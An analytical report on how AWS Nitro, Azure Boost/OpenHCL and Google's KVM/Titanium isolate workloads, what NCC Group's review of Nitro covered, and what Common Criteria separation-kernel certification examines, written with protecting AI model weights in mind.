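*Introducing Microsoft Azure Boost Preview* (Uritsky, 2023) describes Boost as moving networking, storage and host management onto dedicated hardware. According to Microsoft, that hardware has two main parts. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits Microsoft can reconfigure after installing it, handles network and storage data. A separate system-on-chip runs its own version of Linux and handles management operations. It accepts only code that Microsoft has signed, and its access controls limit each program to the privileges it needs.

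Boost resembles the Nitro Cards, and Microsoft says Boost puts Azure's control-plane services and customers' workloads on separate hardware. But Microsoft's *Azure IaaS* credits Boost only with "reducing the attack surface of the host operating system", which implies that the host still runs Windows. Microsoft's account of isolation also still includes a fabric agent in the root partition of every server. Microsoft does not disclose in these descriptions which of the agent's duties have moved to Boost.

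Boost also isn't on every Azure server. When Microsoft announced that it had doubled network speeds to 400 gigabits per second, it said more than a quarter of its fleet had Boost. A lab would have to check whether the type of machine it rents has it.

### OpenHCL

A guest needs the right drivers to use Boost's devices directly, and many existing system images lack them. Microsoft's solution is OpenHCL, a small software layer that runs inside the virtual machine but that the guest's operating system can't access. *OpenHCL* (Pulapaka, 2024) describes it as a minimal Linux kernel and a device-handling program written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Hyper-V can divide a virtual machine into "virtual trust levels", and OpenHCL runs at a more privileged level than the customer's kernel. It translates the guest's ordinary device requests into ones that Boost supports, so the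 customer doesn't have to change the image.

Each guest has its own copy of this device code, which limits the damage from a bug, as in the seL4 design that Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems analysed. But every copy still depends on the same hypervisor, and guests share the Boost hardware, so Pulapaka's claim that a virtual machine's layer "doesn't share anything with the Host or other VMs" is too strong.

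OpenHCL also runs a virtual TPM. When one of Azure's Trusted Launch machines starts, the TPM records the measurements used for attestation. It has to run at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system, because otherwise an intruder in the guest could steal the TPM's secrets.

### Google's KVM and its replacement for QEMU

Google built its cloud on KVM, as AWS later did with Nitro. Google wrote its own device emulator instead of using QEMU, the usual one for KVM. Honig and Porter (2017), in *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud*, explain that QEMU supports many processor architectures and devices, while Google's emulator supports one architecture and relatively few devices. Google could therefore keep it simpler and test its components separately. VENOM, a serious flaw in QEMU, did not affect Google's cloud.

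Google also removed parts of KVM that it did not need, including an old mouse driver, and limited the instructions that KVM would emulate. Its engineers found nine vulnerabilities in KVM, about half by reviewing the code and the rest by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

Google was also moving emulation code out of the kernel. The advantage, according to an account of a talk by Honig in the Linux news site LWN, is that if an attacker takes over an emulator running as an ordinary program, the operating system's access controls can still restrict it. But a bug inside KVM gives the attacker control of the kernel that enforces those controls.

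Honig and Porter present their emulator's lack of known security problems as an advantage over QEMU. This is weak evidence, because outsiders have had far more opportunity to study QEMU's public code. Their post dates from January 2017, so it shows how Google approached the problem then, but not what its servers run now.

### Titan and Titanium

Google's Titanium is a group of security chips and offload hardware. Its offload processors handle and encrypt network and storage traffic. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) does not give the hypervisor's size or list the software that remains on the main processor. But it mentions that Google fuzzes the code in "Host ring0", so some privileged software still runs on the host.

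Google's Titan chip, a small microcontroller, sits between the server's boot storage and the processors that start from it. The boot process verifies the signature on each component, and a machine that fails cannot join the production fleet. Titan also reports measurements of the code to Google's control plane. Google can revoke old firmware with known flaws, so an attacker cannot reinstall it.

Someone with physical access can tamper with the wires between a separate chip and the processor. Google therefore also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into the silicon. It measures a chip's firmware from inside the chip, where tampering is much harder. Google describes Caliptra as suitable for ordinary processors, GPUs and TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips. Caliptra could help with accelerator firmware, which AWS's account of the Nitro Security Chip leaves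 unclear, but the Titanium document does not specify which accelerators contain it.

Google's stated principle is to distrust everything outside the chip package, including circuit boards, connectors and cables. AWS's design relies more on guarded buildings and a private PCIe connection inside the server. Google had not fully applied its principle in 2024, because it was still adding encryption to PCIe links. It encrypted main memory on machines with confidential computing and at less secure edge sites, which implies that some servers in its main data centres had unencrypted memory.

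### The three designs compared

The table gives the answers for each provider's current design, except where it states an earlier date.

| Question | AWS Nitro | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which functions left the main processor? | Networking, storage, their encryption, and control software | On Boost servers, networking, storage and control-plane services | Networking, storage and their encryption. Any move of other control software is undisclosed in the Titanium document |
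| What privileged software remains on it? | Nitro Hypervisor, with no shell or networking stack | Hyper-V, a reduced Windows host and, in some guests, OpenHCL | In 2017, KVM and Google's own device emulator. The current list is undisclosed in the Titanium document |
| Can staff log in or read guest memory? | AWS says neither is possible, and its Service Terms rule out access to customers' content | Microsoft says staff have no standing access but can get temporary access. It makes no separate promise about ordinary guests' memory | Google Cloud says staff cannot log in beneath guests. It offers confidential computing as added protection for memory |
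| What anchors the boot process? | Nitro Controller or Nitro Security Chip, depending on the AWS account | Cerberus, a separate security chip | Titan, with Caliptra inside individual chips |
| What can a customer verify remotely? | The contents of an enclave or an attestable instance | A guest's boot sequence, or a confidential virtual machine | A confidential virtual machine |

The largest difference is that Azure uses a Windows host. An attacker who escaped from a guest into the root partition would find a working operating system with direct access to the server's devices. Azure sells "isolated" virtual machine sizes that give one customer a whole server, so no other customer on that server can attempt such an escape, but the host operating system and the staff who maintain it remain.

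The providers also treat staff access differently. AWS and Google describe technical barriers to logging in, while Microsoft describes a procedure for approving access. Pulapaka writes that Microsoft staff "do NOT typically log onto" Azure's host machines, which is much weaker than saying that they cannot. When a support engineer needs more access, the process works as follows:

1. The engineer requests temporary privileges from an automated service.
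2. Microsoft explains that the service considers what the engineer wants to reach, how they signed in and what permissions they have. It may also require a manager's approval.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, such as a remote desktop session on the customer's virtual machine, a service called Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve it.

Customers have to turn on Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, which Microsoft says isn't available for every service. Microsoft logs staff access, and outside auditors check samples of it. These controls should deter abuse and help investigators afterwards, but they may not stop an approved engineer from copying weights. A technical barrier is better protection if it works as described. The evidence for Google's barrier is a general security document in which the company writes that its hardware "helps ensure" this protection. AWS has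 made the stronger public commitment by putting its claim in a contract.

Both barriers also depend on the code that providers install. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* lists the software supply chain and administrative access as the two main ways into Google's production systems.

Customers have little direct evidence about any provider's host. Titan sends its reports to Google, and Microsoft uses Azure's host attestation to decide whether a server may accept work. These checks protect the provider against altered machines but give the customer no independent evidence that the host is sound. Trusted Launch and Nitro's attestation produce evidence for customers, but it describes the guest and relies on the provider's hypervisor. To verify a guest without trusting that hypervisor, the customer needs evidence from the processor.

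### Encrypting memory against the hypervisor

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features for running "confidential" virtual machines. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot obtain, so the hypervisor can start the guest and give it memory and processor time but cannot read its private data. The processor produces a signed measurement of what it loaded, which the customer can check before sending secrets.

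Memory encryption removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base for confidentiality, though the hypervisor can still stop the guest from running. AWS keeps the Nitro hypervisor in the trusted computing base and tries to make it small enough to trust. A customer who chooses memory encryption relies more on AMD or Intel, whose hardware and firmware must enforce the boundary between guest and hypervisor. Researchers have found ways around that boundary, particularly with physical access.

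Google's list of threats shows why a provider might want both approaches. If an attacker escapes from a virtual machine, Google Cloud lists confidential computing as the protection for data that other guests are using, while Titan's role is to stop the attacker from making lasting changes to the machine. A customer without confidential computing therefore depends on the hypervisor to prevent the escape.

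Memory encryption can protect weights from other customers and from the provider's staff, but not from an intruder inside the lab's own virtual machine.

An operating system usually needs changes to run in encrypted memory, because it has to keep private pages separate from those it shares with the host. *Confidential Computing VMs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes two arrangements for Hyper-V, one in which the guest's operating system handles the encryption itself and one in which a "paravisor" handles much of it for the guest. With TDX, the paravisor runs in an outer virtual machine and the customer's operating system runs in one nested inside it.

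OpenHCL can serve as this paravisor. A lab that uses it no longer has to trust Hyper-V or the Windows host with its secrets, but it must trust OpenHCL, which Microsoft also wrote. OpenHCL's code is public, so outsiders can examine it. In August 2026, Microsoft reported that it had cut the performance loss in confidential virtual machines from about 3% to 1% for processor- and memory-intensive work.

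A network card cannot read a confidential guest's private memory, so the guest has to copy outgoing data into a shared area called a bounce buffer, where the card reads it. Uritsky explains that the extra copying and encryption slow down networking and storage. The newest version of Boost can avoid both steps by proving its identity to the guest and then reading the guest's memory over an encrypted PCIe link, but the Boost hardware then becomes part of the guest's trusted computing base. Microsoft released the first machines with the new version as a preview in November 2025.

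Accelerators create the same problem for AI models, because the weights have to be loaded into the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor's encryption doesn't cover. The lab can keep the weights from the provider throughout only if the accelerator also supports confidential computing and the lab's guest virtual machine checks the accelerator's attestation before sending them.

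## What outside reviewers of Nitro examined

Most of the evidence about cloud designs so far comes from the companies that built them. The main outside check on Nitro is a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022. NCC Group concluded that Nitro's design supports AWS's claims that its staff cannot reach customers' data. The reviewers did not evaluate the Nitro Hypervisor or test a running server, so the review provides little evidence about how well Nitro isolates customers from one another.

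The review covers Nitro servers as AWS presented them in early 2023. It does not distinguish CPU-only servers from servers with accelerators, and it predates both instance attestation and the Nitro Isolation Engine.

### Interviews and documents

NCC Group's *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the page that released the English edition, describes an architecture review of "specific claims AWS made for the security of the Nitro System APIs". These APIs are the administrative commands AWS operators use to manage a server.

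In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of their report, Redford and Kuan (2023) explain that they relied mainly on interviews and on design documents from AWS. They spoke to several of the Nitro team's most senior engineers, including its lead engineer, and AWS showed them more material by screen share. They also used an AWS system to read five internal documents, without making copies. One, which was partly redacted, described how AWS distributes Nitro software. The reviewers therefore saw much more than the public can, but all of it came from AWS.

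They assessed seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, also lists in English:

1. AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on that server.
3. Employees have no mechanism for accessing customer content on a server's local storage or on encrypted EBS volumes.
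4. Employees have no mechanism for accessing encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs access to these APIs.
7. Servers can run only tested and signed software that comes from an authenticated and authorised deployment service. No employee can put code on a server directly.

Redford and Kuan found that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven. They also found that operators can get into a server only through the administrative APIs, which other employees, including Nitro's developers, cannot use.

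The report is about ten pages long, and most of its explanations are brief. The most detailed one covers how AWS limits operators. Each request must carry a short-lived token that is valid only for particular resources. AWS issues the token according to the operator's identity and permissions, and the server independently checks the operator's permission before acting. Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. AWS also monitors the logs for suspicious patterns, and the reviewers report that its internal attack exercises show the monitoring works.

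According to Redford and Kuan, AWS chose a design in which a malicious insider would cause about as much harm as a small hardware failure. This makes sense for outages, which get worse as more servers fail, but is less reassuring for frontier weights, because a thief needs only one copy. If an administrative command turned out to expose guests' memory, a quota on the number of machines would add little protection.

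### What NCC Group left out

The exclusions cover most of Nitro's trusted computing base:

- **The Nitro Hypervisor.** It controls the stage-2 tables that keep one guest out of another's memory.
- **The Nitro Cards, with their firmware and software.** The cards can read and write guests' memory by DMA.
- **EC2's control services in general.** When a customer attaches an encrypted volume, for example, the control plane identifies the server that should receive the key.
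- **The physical environment and its security.** The reviewers considered how the server boots and how its cards interact, but not whether either would withstand a physical attack.

Even for the parts within their scope, Redford and Kuan did not review the implementation in detail or run any hands-on tests, so they could reject a claim only if the design did not support it. Suppose a firmware bug made a card return part of a guest's memory in response to a malformed command. AWS's claim about administrative APIs would then be false on real servers, but reviewers of the design could still find it supported, because the design contains no command for reading memory. Redford and Kuan say they do not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the implementation matches the design.

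A design review can still uncover ways for staff to reach customers' data, such as an emergency login or a command that moves the data to where staff can read it. The reviewers looked for these and found none, which makes it less likely that AWS built one in. For a lab that rents whole servers, protection from AWS staff may matter more than isolation between customers.

### What AWS says the review showed

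In AWS's announcement, AWS vice president Liguori wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims", which is accurate if "claims" means the seven he lists. But the announcement's title refers to Nitro's "confidential compute capabilities", and AWS uses similar wording on its product page. That phrase is broader than the review, which did not assess Nitro Enclaves or any other technology for protecting data from the customer's own staff.

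Later statements are also too broad. Wilson's 2026 slides say that the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", but AWS makes many claims besides the seven. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) that third parties like NCC Group have "independently validated our approach". He says this just after describing the limits on operators, which NCC Group did assess, but he then turns to the isolation of instances from one another, and a reader could easily assume that the validation covers this too.

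The table shows how far the 2023 review supports several claims that matter to an AI lab.

| Claim about Nitro | Support from the 2023 review |
|---|---|
| AWS staff cannot log in to a server or use administrative APIs to read customer content | Yes, for the design |
| AWS staff cannot read encrypted volumes or encrypted network traffic | Yes, for the design |
| The code on production servers follows the design | None. The reviewers did not check the implementation |
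| One customer cannot read another's memory | None. The hypervisor and the cards were out of scope |
| Guests do not leak data through shared caches | None. This was not among the seven claims |
| An intruder in a parent instance cannot read its enclave | None. This was not among the seven claims |
| A person with physical access cannot extract data | None. Physical attacks were out of scope |
| AWS staff cannot read weights in an accelerator's memory | Indirect. The findings on logins and APIs are general, but the report does not discuss accelerators |

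Wilson's slides list no other outside review of Nitro, so the 2023 report still seems to be AWS's main independent evidence on staff access. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine.

### How other reviews compare

Cloud providers usually pay for reviews of their own systems, and payment alone does not make a review weak. What the reviewers could see and test matters more. Other work by NCC Group and by Trail of Bits, another security company, gives some idea of what the Nitro review lacked.

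Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) began a series about enclaves, the isolated compartments that customers can create inside an instance. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) is NCC Group's review of Amazon EKS, AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI models on TPU servers for mobile users.

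| | Nitro (2023) | Nitro Enclaves (2024) | Amazon EKS (2025) | Private AI Compute (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | AWS, which hired NCC Group | Trail of Bits | AWS, which hired NCC Group | Google, which hired NCC Group |
| What could the reviewers see? | Engineers and internal design documents | Public documents, public code and working enclaves | Engineers and internal design documents | Engineers, internal documents, configurations and some source code |
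| What did they test? | Nothing hands-on | A few behaviours inside enclaves | Nothing hands-on | Mostly code and configurations, with a few practical checks |
| What did they leave out or assume? | Left out the hypervisor, cards, control services and physical security | Assumed that the hypervisor works correctly | Left out attackers other than AWS staff | Left out the AMD platform that isolates processor-based servers |
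| What was the result? | Support for all seven claims | Advice for developers | Support for all eight claims | Eleven findings |

Trail of Bits chose its subject because it considered AWS's documentation of Enclaves incomplete. It was therefore more independent than NCC Group but had much less inside information. Its September 2024 post, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves: Attack surface*, assumes that an attacker fully controls the parent instance but that the hypervisor is trustworthy. Those are the right assumptions for a lab that wants to protect an enclave from an intruder in its own virtual machine, but they mean the post provides no evidence on whether the hypervisor is trustworthy.

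Trail of Bits found that an enclave may share the Level 3 cache with its parent, even though the two don't share processor cores. An intruder in the parent could then try to infer secrets from the enclave's pattern of memory use, although Trail of Bits considers it debatable whether this would work in practice. A lab could avoid this risk by renting more than one complete section of the processor and reserving one for the enclave. This is expensive, and the enclave's attestation would also have to include the arrangement so that its users could confirm it.

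The post also reports that when Trail of Bits started an enclave without its usual clock source, the enclave's date was 30 November 1999. An attacker who controls an enclave's clock could make the enclave accept an expired certificate, so the post recommends that developers check which clock is in use. The third post in the series, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves: KMS integration* (2026), describes attacks on the communication between an enclave and AWS's key service, along with operational risks that remain even if the cryptography is correct. A lab that used an enclave to release the keys to its weights would depend on this connection.

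The EKS review closely resembles the Nitro review. It took six calendar weeks and relied on interviews and documents, and all eight claims it assessed concern access by AWS staff. Across the two reviews, NCC Group assessed 15 AWS claims and found that the design fully supports every one. In EKS, a list of permitted commands and arguments prevents operators from reading customers' data. Natesan and Leadbeater reviewed neither the commands on the list nor the code that checks operators' requests. Their report also relies on Nitro's isolation to protect data in memory but does not test it.

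NCC Group's review at Google was much more extensive, with ten consultants spending a total of 100 person-days on it. They read all the code of the server that receives users' requests, examined a communications library and looked through more than 370 connections to other Google services. They rated three of their 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. The findings included that an attacker could exhaust a program's memory by sending many messages, and that the timing of requests might reveal which user had sent a query.

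The Google review also shows that practical checks can raise issues an interview might miss. Google had disabled core dumps, which save a program's memory when it crashes and could expose private data. When NCC Group asked for evidence, Google shared its screen and showed that crashes in three programs produced no dump. But the reviewers noticed that staff could still see the programs' error output. Google replied that it removes private data from that output, and NCC Group had to rely on Google for part of that assurance.

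Anderson and colleagues studied protections for users' data rather than model weights, and assessed Google's hardened TPU platform only as part of the overall architecture. One of their arguments still applies to weights. Practical AI systems have to compute on readable data, because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a modern model. The hardware's maker could therefore always add a way to copy that data, and customers have to trust it not to. An accelerator also needs the weights in a form it can use, so a lab has to trust the accelerator's maker in the same way.

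Reviewers can also attack a working system directly. NCC Group's 2025 assessment of Google's Confidential Space, a service for isolated workloads, consisted mainly of dynamic testing in a production environment, according to its *Public Report*. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing WhatsApp's private AI processing for Meta. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity. One of the eight was that the system's attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a verifier could not be sure that the evidence was current.

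These results show that NCC Group's clean report on Nitro cannot be compared directly with the findings of a more thorough review, because reviewers who read no code will rarely find mistakes in it. The results don't show that Nitro has similar faults.

### Signed updates as a way in for AWS staff

If AWS's design works as described, a corrupt employee who wanted a lab's weights would have to change the software that runs on the server. The attack could go as follows:

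1. A developer adds code that copies a guest's memory, and disguises it as an ordinary feature or an accidental bug.
2. The change gets through AWS's reviews and tests.
3. AWS's build system signs the new version.
4. The deployment service delivers it, and the server accepts it because the signature is valid.

The lab might notice nothing, because a hypervisor update needs no restart and leaves an enclave's measurements unchanged.

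A signature shows that code came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. An intruder who takes over the build system can therefore get malicious code signed without help from an employee. AWS Community's *Creating Attestable Builds with AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose build system attackers had breached by December 2020. The attackers inserted malicious code into signed updates that went to thousands of customers, including government agencies.

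Redford and Kuan address this risk in their analysis of the claim that servers run only tested and signed software. They describe several safeguards:

- A software change must pass through more than one path before AWS can deploy it.
- The keys that anchor trust in updates are on protected systems, which people with lower levels of access cannot administer.
- Nitro components have protected update mechanisms from the time of manufacture, and AWS can return them to their original secure state.
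- Controls prevent anyone from moving a component between environments, for example from testing to production.

The reviewers conclude that these procedures would prevent a malicious person from inserting unauthorised functions, even with the access of an AWS operator or a Nitro developer. This is a strong conclusion for a review based on interviews and documents. They did not try to get a malicious change approved, and AWS had given them only part of the document about software distribution. Their report does not state how many people must approve a change, who controls the signing keys, or how AWS would recognise a deliberate flaw that looked like a mistake.

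The conclusion also rests partly on the argument that AWS has no business reason to let employees see customers' data, and that authorised staff have incentives to prevent malicious changes. This is plausible for the company as a whole, but a large bribe or a threat could change an individual's incentives, and frontier weights are valuable enough to attract both.

In their review of EKS, Natesan and Leadbeater found that changes to the service's administrative APIs always need review and approval by more than one person. They say the EKS process follows AWS's established release procedures, but examining those procedures in detail was outside their scope.

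Requiring several people to approve a change is a good defence against one corrupt or coerced employee. It offers much less protection if AWS itself decides to make the change, or if a government compels it to, because the change would then be authorised and the usual approvals and signatures would not stop it. The French edition of the Nitro report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), expressly gives no assurance about future departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced into them.

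In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access design*, AWS says that its restricted APIs protect customers from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". This claim is reasonable for an individual operator under pressure, who has no command that would disclose the data. NCC Group's reports do not establish that customers would also be protected if AWS as a company were under pressure.

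NCC Group described this problem more directly in its review of Google's Private AI Compute. Anderson and colleagues write that the system strongly protects against malicious insiders, but that users' data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For instance, Google could make its central authorisation service approve a modified server that copies the data elsewhere. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable, and AWS has a similar power over Nitro.

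A provider can at least make a secret change easier to detect. Google publishes a cryptographic digest of each Private AI Compute server program in a ledger before the program handles any traffic. An auditor can compare the programs in use with the ledger and look for versions that should not be there. When NCC Group reviewed the system, only auditors with access to Google's internal systems could do this, and NCC Group was unsure whether the ledger covered every security-relevant configuration file. Redford and Kuan do not describe a public ledger for Nitro.

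## What certification and government approval examine

NCC Group reviewed a set of claims that AWS had chosen. Certification is stricter, because a licensed lab examines the product against a published standard and a government body checks the lab's work. Several separation kernels have certificates under the Common Criteria, the main international standard. Nitro does not seem to have a Common Criteria certificate, since Wilson's slides on its assurance mention none.

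The separation-kernel certificates cover embedded processors and, in some cases, ordinary x86 and Arm processors. None lists an AI accelerator as part of the certified product.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the exact product the lab will examine, the threats the product should resist, the conditions it depends on, and how thorough the examination will be. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one class of product. Governments often write protection profiles for products they want to buy.

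The lab then studies the developer's documents, tests the product and tries to break its security. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) manages, assigns validators to monitor the lab. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the developer hires and pays the lab. NCC Group's review of Nitro had the same commercial arrangement, but a certification lab cannot agree to skip the source code if the chosen evaluation level requires it.

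The vendor still decides where the product's boundary lies. It can leave a risky component outside the security target or assume that a certain kind of attacker doesn't exist. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without the security target.

The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how much evidence the lab examines, not how much the product protects. A product with very few security claims can therefore still reach a high level. The table compares two levels in version 3.1 of the standard.

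| Evidence | EAL4 | EAL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The developer makes it available and links a sample of it to the design | The developer links all of it to the design |
| Design | A description of each module, mostly in ordinary language | A complete description in semiformal notation |
| Internal structure | No separate requirement | The developer must show that the code is well structured and no more complex than necessary |
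| Security policy | No mathematical model | A formal model, with an argument that the product's specified functions agree with it |
| Attacker in the penetration tests | "Enhanced-basic" ability | "High" ability |

A semiformal notation has a fixed syntax and defined meanings but, unlike a formal notation, does not support mathematical proof. Vendors can also add individual requirements from higher levels, which they usually indicate with a plus sign, as in "EAL5+".

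The *Common Criteria* page from SYSGO, which makes the PikeOS separation kernel, describes EAL3 to EAL5 as sufficient for most security uses of a real-time operating system. SYSGO has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product certified at EAL5. A buyer worried about the most capable state attackers would want at least the penetration testing of EAL6.

### What the US separation-kernel profile demanded

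The most detailed government standard considered here is the NSA Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). "High robustness" meant the kernel should protect very valuable data against sophisticated attackers. The profile combines requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with new ones, so it has no EAL of its own.

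The profile's central requirement is a policy that blocks every flow of information between partitions unless the configuration explicitly allows it. The profile describes a flow by the subject that causes it (such as a running program), the resource involved (such as a block of memory), and the mode (such as reading or writing).

A kernel can apply one set of rules to everything in a partition, or it can add finer rules for individual subjects. With finer rules, the kernel consults two tables. PA contains the rules between partitions, and SA contains the rules between particular subjects and resources. The kernel allows subject s to use resource r in mode m in either of two cases:

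- SA(s, r, m) = allow.
- SA(s, r, m) is blank, and PA(partition of s, partition of r, m) = allow.

It refuses everything else. If one operation would cause several flows, the kernel must refuse the whole operation unless the rules allow every flow.

Suppose an AI lab puts its model in one partition and its network software in another. PA lets programs in the model partition write to the network partition, because answers have to reach users. The lab can still add an SA rule that stops the weight-loading program from writing to the outgoing buffer. That rule overrides the general permission, so an attacker who took over the loader could not send the weights out directly.

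The profile also applies this principle of least privilege to the kernel itself. Each internal module should have only the powers it needs, so that a fault in one does less damage to the others. The developer has to leave out functions that do not help enforce security, and must justify any exception.

A public cloud creates and removes guests all day, so it could not use a fixed configuration. The profile allows more change than Rushby's early kernel did. The simplest option is to stop the machine and load a new configuration. A kernel may also switch between prepared configurations while running, or let an authorised program create and destroy partitions within limits that the kernel enforces. The last option is close to what a cloud host does, but the policy then also depends on the program that requests the changes, so that program must be trustworthy too. On a Nitro server, the evaluation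 would therefore have to include the Controller and EC2's control plane.

A developer could even allow unrestricted changes, but the profile warns that a secure change would then be difficult to define. It cites a mathematical result that no general procedure can decide whether arbitrary changes to access rights are safe.

### The evidence behind the kernel

The profile's demands for evidence go well beyond a design review:

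- **Formal models.** The developer must write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove that a formal version of the kernel's functional specification agrees with it. The detailed design only has to be semiformal, so the profile does not require a mathematical proof that the source code enforces the policy.
- **Testing.** The evaluators must rerun all the developer's tests, whereas EAL6 requires only a sample. They must also run tests of their own.
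- **Covert channels.** A covert channel is an unintended path that can carry information in breach of the policy, for example through timing. The developer must search for such channels systematically, estimate their capacity and describe the worst case. NSA evaluators then check selected results by testing.
- **Penetration testing.** NSA evaluators must look for vulnerabilities independently and attack the kernel themselves.
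- **Hardware.** The evaluation includes the hardware and firmware beneath the kernel. The developer must test every interface that an untrusted program can reach.

A covert channel with an estimated capacity of 100 bits per second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds, but would need about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of weights. A slow channel therefore endangers the keys that protect stored weights much more than it endangers the weights in memory.

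The profile excludes some attackers that an AI lab would worry about. It assumes suitable physical security and trustworthy people wherever the kernel's security depends on them, so it offers little evidence of protection against a corrupt administrator or someone who opens the server. If covert channels remain, it also assumes that the programs on the machine can be trusted not to exploit them. That may be reasonable on a military aircraft, where one organisation approves all the software, but it is less so in a public cloud, where other customers can run any program they like.

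The profile also warns that a conforming kernel alone does not give enough confidence in the larger system around it. That system's designer must decide which flows to allow, and the evaluation does not cover those choices.

### INTEGRITY-178B and the end of the profile

Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system for embedded computers, was certified against the profile on 1 September 2008. It has no file system, shell or user logins. A system architect writes a fixed configuration file that defines the partitions, their resources and the permitted flows between them.

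The certificate covered one version of the kernel on one type of circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. According to NIAP, the product met the profile's requirements for high robustness but technically satisfied no EAL. NIAP's later *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), dated 31 January, covers a newer version on the same processor. However, it gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", which may explain why people often describe the kernel as certified at EAL6+.

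The first evaluation went much deeper than NCC Group's review of Nitro. Green Hills had automated tests for every instruction and every branch in the code, and the lab ran all of them. Existing evaluation methods did not cover some of the profile's requirements, so the lab developed new methods. An NSA team then attacked the kernel with commercial and in-house tools. By August 2008, the team had concluded that the kernel resisted highly capable attackers.

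But the product was much simpler than a cloud server. The evaluated version included no privileged device drivers, although a system builder could put drivers in the partitions. An accelerator would need a driver, and the evaluation would have covered neither that driver nor the accelerator's firmware.

Some covert channels also remained, and the kernel could reduce their capacity below any chosen limit only by sacrificing performance. Customers who wanted a specific limit needed more analysis than the manual provided, and Green Hills offered to support that analysis under contract. AWS faces a similar trade-off when it gives each instance whole processor cores, because unused cores are expensive.

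The NSA withdrew the profile on 1 September 2011, according to sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, an entry in a database of security certificates. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. One of the supporting papers was about separation kernels on ordinary workstations. A modern cloud server with several accelerators is more complicated than a workstation, so the NSA's reasons apply at least as strongly to it.

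Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the NSA still considered separation kernels a sound choice for critical systems and advised industry to keep consulting the profile. The agency stopped supporting certification of operating systems in general and instead examined the evidence for a whole system in its operating environment.

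### Certified kernels and hypervisors since then

PikeOS is a current example of a certified separation kernel. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified it at EAL5 with several additions on 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC processors (*PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3*, 2022). The certificate is dated 20 September 2022 and is valid until 19 September 2027. A second certificate (BSI, 2023) covers the kernel on two embedded processors until September 2028.

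The additions bring PikeOS close to EAL6 in some respects. The developer linked all the source code to the design, and the lab tested whether the kernel could resist highly capable attackers. However, the additions listed in BSI's certification report (2022) do not include a formal model of the security policy, which EAL6 would require. PikeOS also does not conform to any protection profile, so its requirements come from SYSGO's own security target. Like INTEGRITY-178B, it is statically divided into partitions, which suits an aircraft better than a public cloud.

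The L4Re Secure Separation Kernel is closer to a cloud hypervisor because it can run virtual machines and can start, restart and stop them while the system is running. BSI's *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, Version CC 1.0.2* (2026) describes a microkernel that is the only component running at the processor's highest privilege level. Less privileged programs manage memory and devices. Two optional programs provide a virtual network and shared storage that lets several compartments use the same disk without being able to communicate. Xen's designers had hoped to divide Dom0 in roughly this way.

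BSI issued the L4Re certificate in April 2026 under a new EU scheme based on the Common Criteria. It is valid until April 2031, at level EAL4 with an added requirement for handling flaws. L4Re is the kernel that looks most like a cloud hypervisor, but the lab tested it only against "enhanced-basic" attackers, a less demanding test than PikeOS passed. The certificate is therefore weaker evidence that the kernel would resist a capable state, though L4Re is not necessarily less secure than PikeOS. The certificate also assumes that the hardware and firmware work correctly, whereas the US profile would have included them in the evaluation.

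Other countries may recognise only part of a high-level evaluation. BSI explains that the main international agreement recognises evaluations only up to EAL2, plus flaw handling, unless the product follows an internationally agreed protection profile. A separate European agreement recognises them up to EAL4 for most products. A foreign buyer of PikeOS therefore has to decide how far to trust the German scheme for the parts of the evaluation above those levels.

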